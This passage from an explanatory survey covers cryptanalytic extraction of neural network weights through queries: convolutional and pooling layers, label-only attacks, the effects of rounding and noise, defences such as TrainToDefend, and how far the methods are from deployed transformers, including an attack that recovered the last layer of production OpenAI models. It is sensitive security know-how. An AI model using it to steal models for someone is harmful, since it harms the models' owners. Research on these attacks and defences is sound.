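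Sharing also leaves fewer signs to find, because all neurons that use one kernel have the same sign once the attacker has scaled their signatures alike. The 4,704 neurons in the first layer of LeNet-5 use six kernels, so an exhaustive search has to try $2^6=64$ sign combinations instead of $2^{4704}$. This makes the search easy for small networks, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of kernels. A layer with 512 kernels, and so 512 output channels, would have $2^{512}$ combinations.

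The positions of the non-zero weights reveal the architecture. In the small example, every signature has two adjacent non-zero entries, so the kernel's size is two, and the signatures differ by shifts of one place, so its step is one. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, use such patterns to identify the type of layer, the kernel size and step, the number of channels and how the layer treats the picture's edges. A fully connected layer is easy to identify because its pattern has no zeros. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested, both from raw outputs and from labels, with only a few more queries and slightly more running time than the attack on the weights needs.

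Many convolutional layers end with max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small group. This adds a new kind of bend, at inputs where two numbers tie for the largest. The change of slope there is a multiple of the difference between two neurons' weights. In the example it is

$$(2,-1,0,0)-(0,2,-1,0)=(2,-3,1,0).$$

The first non-zero entry is the first kernel weight and the last is the negative of the second kernel weight, so a tie also reveals the kernel. The pattern of non-zero entries shows which neurons the layer pools together.

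Chen, Tang and colleagues used ties and ordinary critical points in the first label-only attack on convolutional networks with max pooling. The attacker can group dual points from different neurons if the neurons share a kernel, and so doesn't need several from the same neuron. The table compares their attack on LeNet-5 with the earlier results they cite, though the times come from different computers.

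| Pooling | Oracle returns | Layers recovered | Time | Queries | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | labels | both convolutional layers | 12.7 hours | 2.1 billion | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Max | raw outputs | both convolutional layers | 42 hours | 164 million | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Average | labels | second convolutional layer | 191 hours | 5.4 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

When the attacker saw only labels, the number of queries rose about 13-fold, compared with roughly 180-fold in the attacks on fully connected networks. The results cover only the two convolutional layers, not the fully connected layers after them.

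Recurrent networks also reuse weights, applying the same layer at each step of a sequence. Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026) extended cryptanalytic extraction to these networks in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*.

### Filling gaps by training

An attacker who has recovered only some of the weights can hold those fixed and train the rest to imitate the oracle. Biswas and colleagues did this using the oracle's labels. They recovered the directions of hidden neurons' weights and estimated the biases from dual points. They then fit the output layer and refined the network on the labels, keeping the recovered rows fixed. The output layer can only be approximate, because labels do not determine it.

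They do not yet have a black-box attack, because their program uses the network's gradients, hidden activations and true weights to recover the directions. They search for the signs with simulated annealing and a related method. Both methods change signs at random and tend to keep changes that improve agreement with stored labels. They don't have to try all $2^d$ combinations, but they aren't guaranteed to find the right one in polynomial time.

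Copies of the two smallest artificial networks agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 inputs not used for fitting. Agreement was only 56% and 58% for two networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, though the copies still did better by three measures than ones trained on labels alone. When the sign search ran without the true weights, it got more signs wrong, but the final predictions still agreed closely.

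The activation function also affected recovery. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. This fits the loss of rank, since a Leaky ReLU neuron never blocks a change completely. Leaky ReLU did not have this advantage in every layer or network.

Hasan and Vassilev also combined extraction with training. They kept the approximate directions and fitted the branch's remaining parameters to its raw outputs. With the copied branch in place of the original, the image classifier gave the same label more than 92% of the time, and its accuracy fell by at most 1.24 percentage points. The rest of the classifier was unchanged, so these figures measure a copy of one branch.

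### Probabilities, rounding and noise

Deployed classifiers often return probabilities instead of raw scores, which adds little work for the attacker. Classifiers usually compute probabilities with the softmax function, so the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between the two raw scores. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 mean that the scores differ by $\ln 2\approx0.69$. An attacker can treat this difference as the output of a slightly altered network and run the raw-output attack on that network.

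If the oracle returns probabilities only for the most likely classes, the results for two inputs may not have two classes in common to compare. Chen, Dong and colleagues move the inputs toward each other until the results share two classes. For a 784-10-10 digit network, the attack took about 0.9 million queries with all ten probabilities and 2.5 million with the top two. For a 20-10-10 network, they report no successful recovery with the top two probabilities.

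Rounding removes the exact outputs that raw-output attacks rely on. If the oracle rounds to four decimal places, each output can be off by up to 0.00005. Estimating a second derivative combines three outputs, counting one of them twice, and divides by the square of the step. With a step of 0.01, the rounding error in the estimate can be as large as 2. With a step of 0.1, it is at most 0.02, but the estimate then covers a wider interval around the point.

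Hasan and Vassilev found this effect in their attack. With a fixed step, rounding the outputs or adding random noise to them greatly reduced recovery. Adapting the step brought the average similarity back to 0.919 with rounding and 0.908 with noise, close to the results with exact outputs.

Attacks on ReLU networks can't enlarge the step so freely, because a long step may switch another neuron. If 2,048 neurons switch along a line of length 1, the average gap between switches is about 0.0005. A slope measured over that distance from outputs rounded to four decimal places can be wrong by 0.2. Doubling the number of neurons halves the gap, so the attacker needs one more binary digit of output for the same accuracy. Modest rounding could therefore stop a raw-output attack on a wide network, but not an attacker who has the resources for the label-only attack, which uses no numerical outputs.

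A defender can instead train a network to be hard to extract. TrainToDefend does this by pulling the weights of neurons in the same layer closer together, which undermines the assumption that each neuron has a distinct signature. Foerster and colleagues had already found that similar weights make the neuron wiggle give wrong answers. But *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) claims to defeat the defence by changing the rule for grouping signatures. If it does, the defence protects only against attackers who use a fixed rule. Qi and colleagues suggest mixing different activation functions in one network as another defence.

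### The distance to deployed transformers

The networks in the extraction experiments are far smaller than GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and 96 blocks. The feed-forward branch in each block takes a vector of 12,288 numbers and has a hidden layer of 49,152 neurons.

| Network | Hidden layers | Widest hidden layer | Weights or parameters | What the attacker recovered |
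|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, photographs | 8 | 256 | 1.25 million | signs, with signatures and earlier layers given |
| ReLU, digits | 1 | 128 | 100,000 | complete network |
| ReLU, photographs | 8 | 8 | 25,000 | copy accurate on 73% of random inputs |
| ReLU, labels only | 6 | 16 | 14,000 | copy with 99.7% to 99.9% agreement |
| PReLU, digits | 1 | 60 | 47,000 | complete network |
| GPT-3, for comparison | 96 blocks | 49,152 | 175 billion | |

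GPT-3 has about 140,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the table. Each of its feed-forward branches has 1.2 billion weights, about a thousand times as many as that whole network.

If the cost grows polynomially, some of the necessary calculations would be feasible even at this size. Solving one system of 49,152 equations takes about $10^{14}$ steps, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds to minutes. Estimating the Hessians of one feed-forward branch with 12,288 inputs would take about 302 million queries, fewer than some attacks on small networks have used. So width alone does not make it infeasible to recover a transformer's weights.

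Access is a greater obstacle, because Hasan and Vassilev assume an attacker who can send vectors straight into one branch, which a customer of a language model normally cannot do. They suggest that such access could arise where a company runs different parts of a model on separate machines. A customer can only send text, which the model divides into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts into vectors. GPT-3 has about 50,000 possible tokens, so each position in the text can hold only one of about 50,000 vectors. The search for a critical point requires trying points halfway between two vectors, which a customer cannot send.

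Attention layers violate another assumption, that small changes pass through a fixed matrix, as they do inside a linear region of a ReLU network. An attention layer calculates from the text how strongly each position influences the others, so the attacker cannot peel off the layers in the usual way.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and a different group of colleagues recovered the last layers of two small, deployed OpenAI language models for under $20. The last layer turns a vector of hidden numbers into a score for each token. If the vector has 1,024 numbers, all the lists of scores lie in a space of 1,024 dimensions, however many tokens there are. An attacker can therefore find the width by collecting more than 1,024 lists and calculating their rank. The same calculation gives the layer's weights up to an unknown invertible matrix, a much larger ambiguity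 than the reordering and rescaling of a ReLU network. The attack takes polynomial time and works with ordinary text as input, but it recovers only the last layer because the layers before it are not linear.
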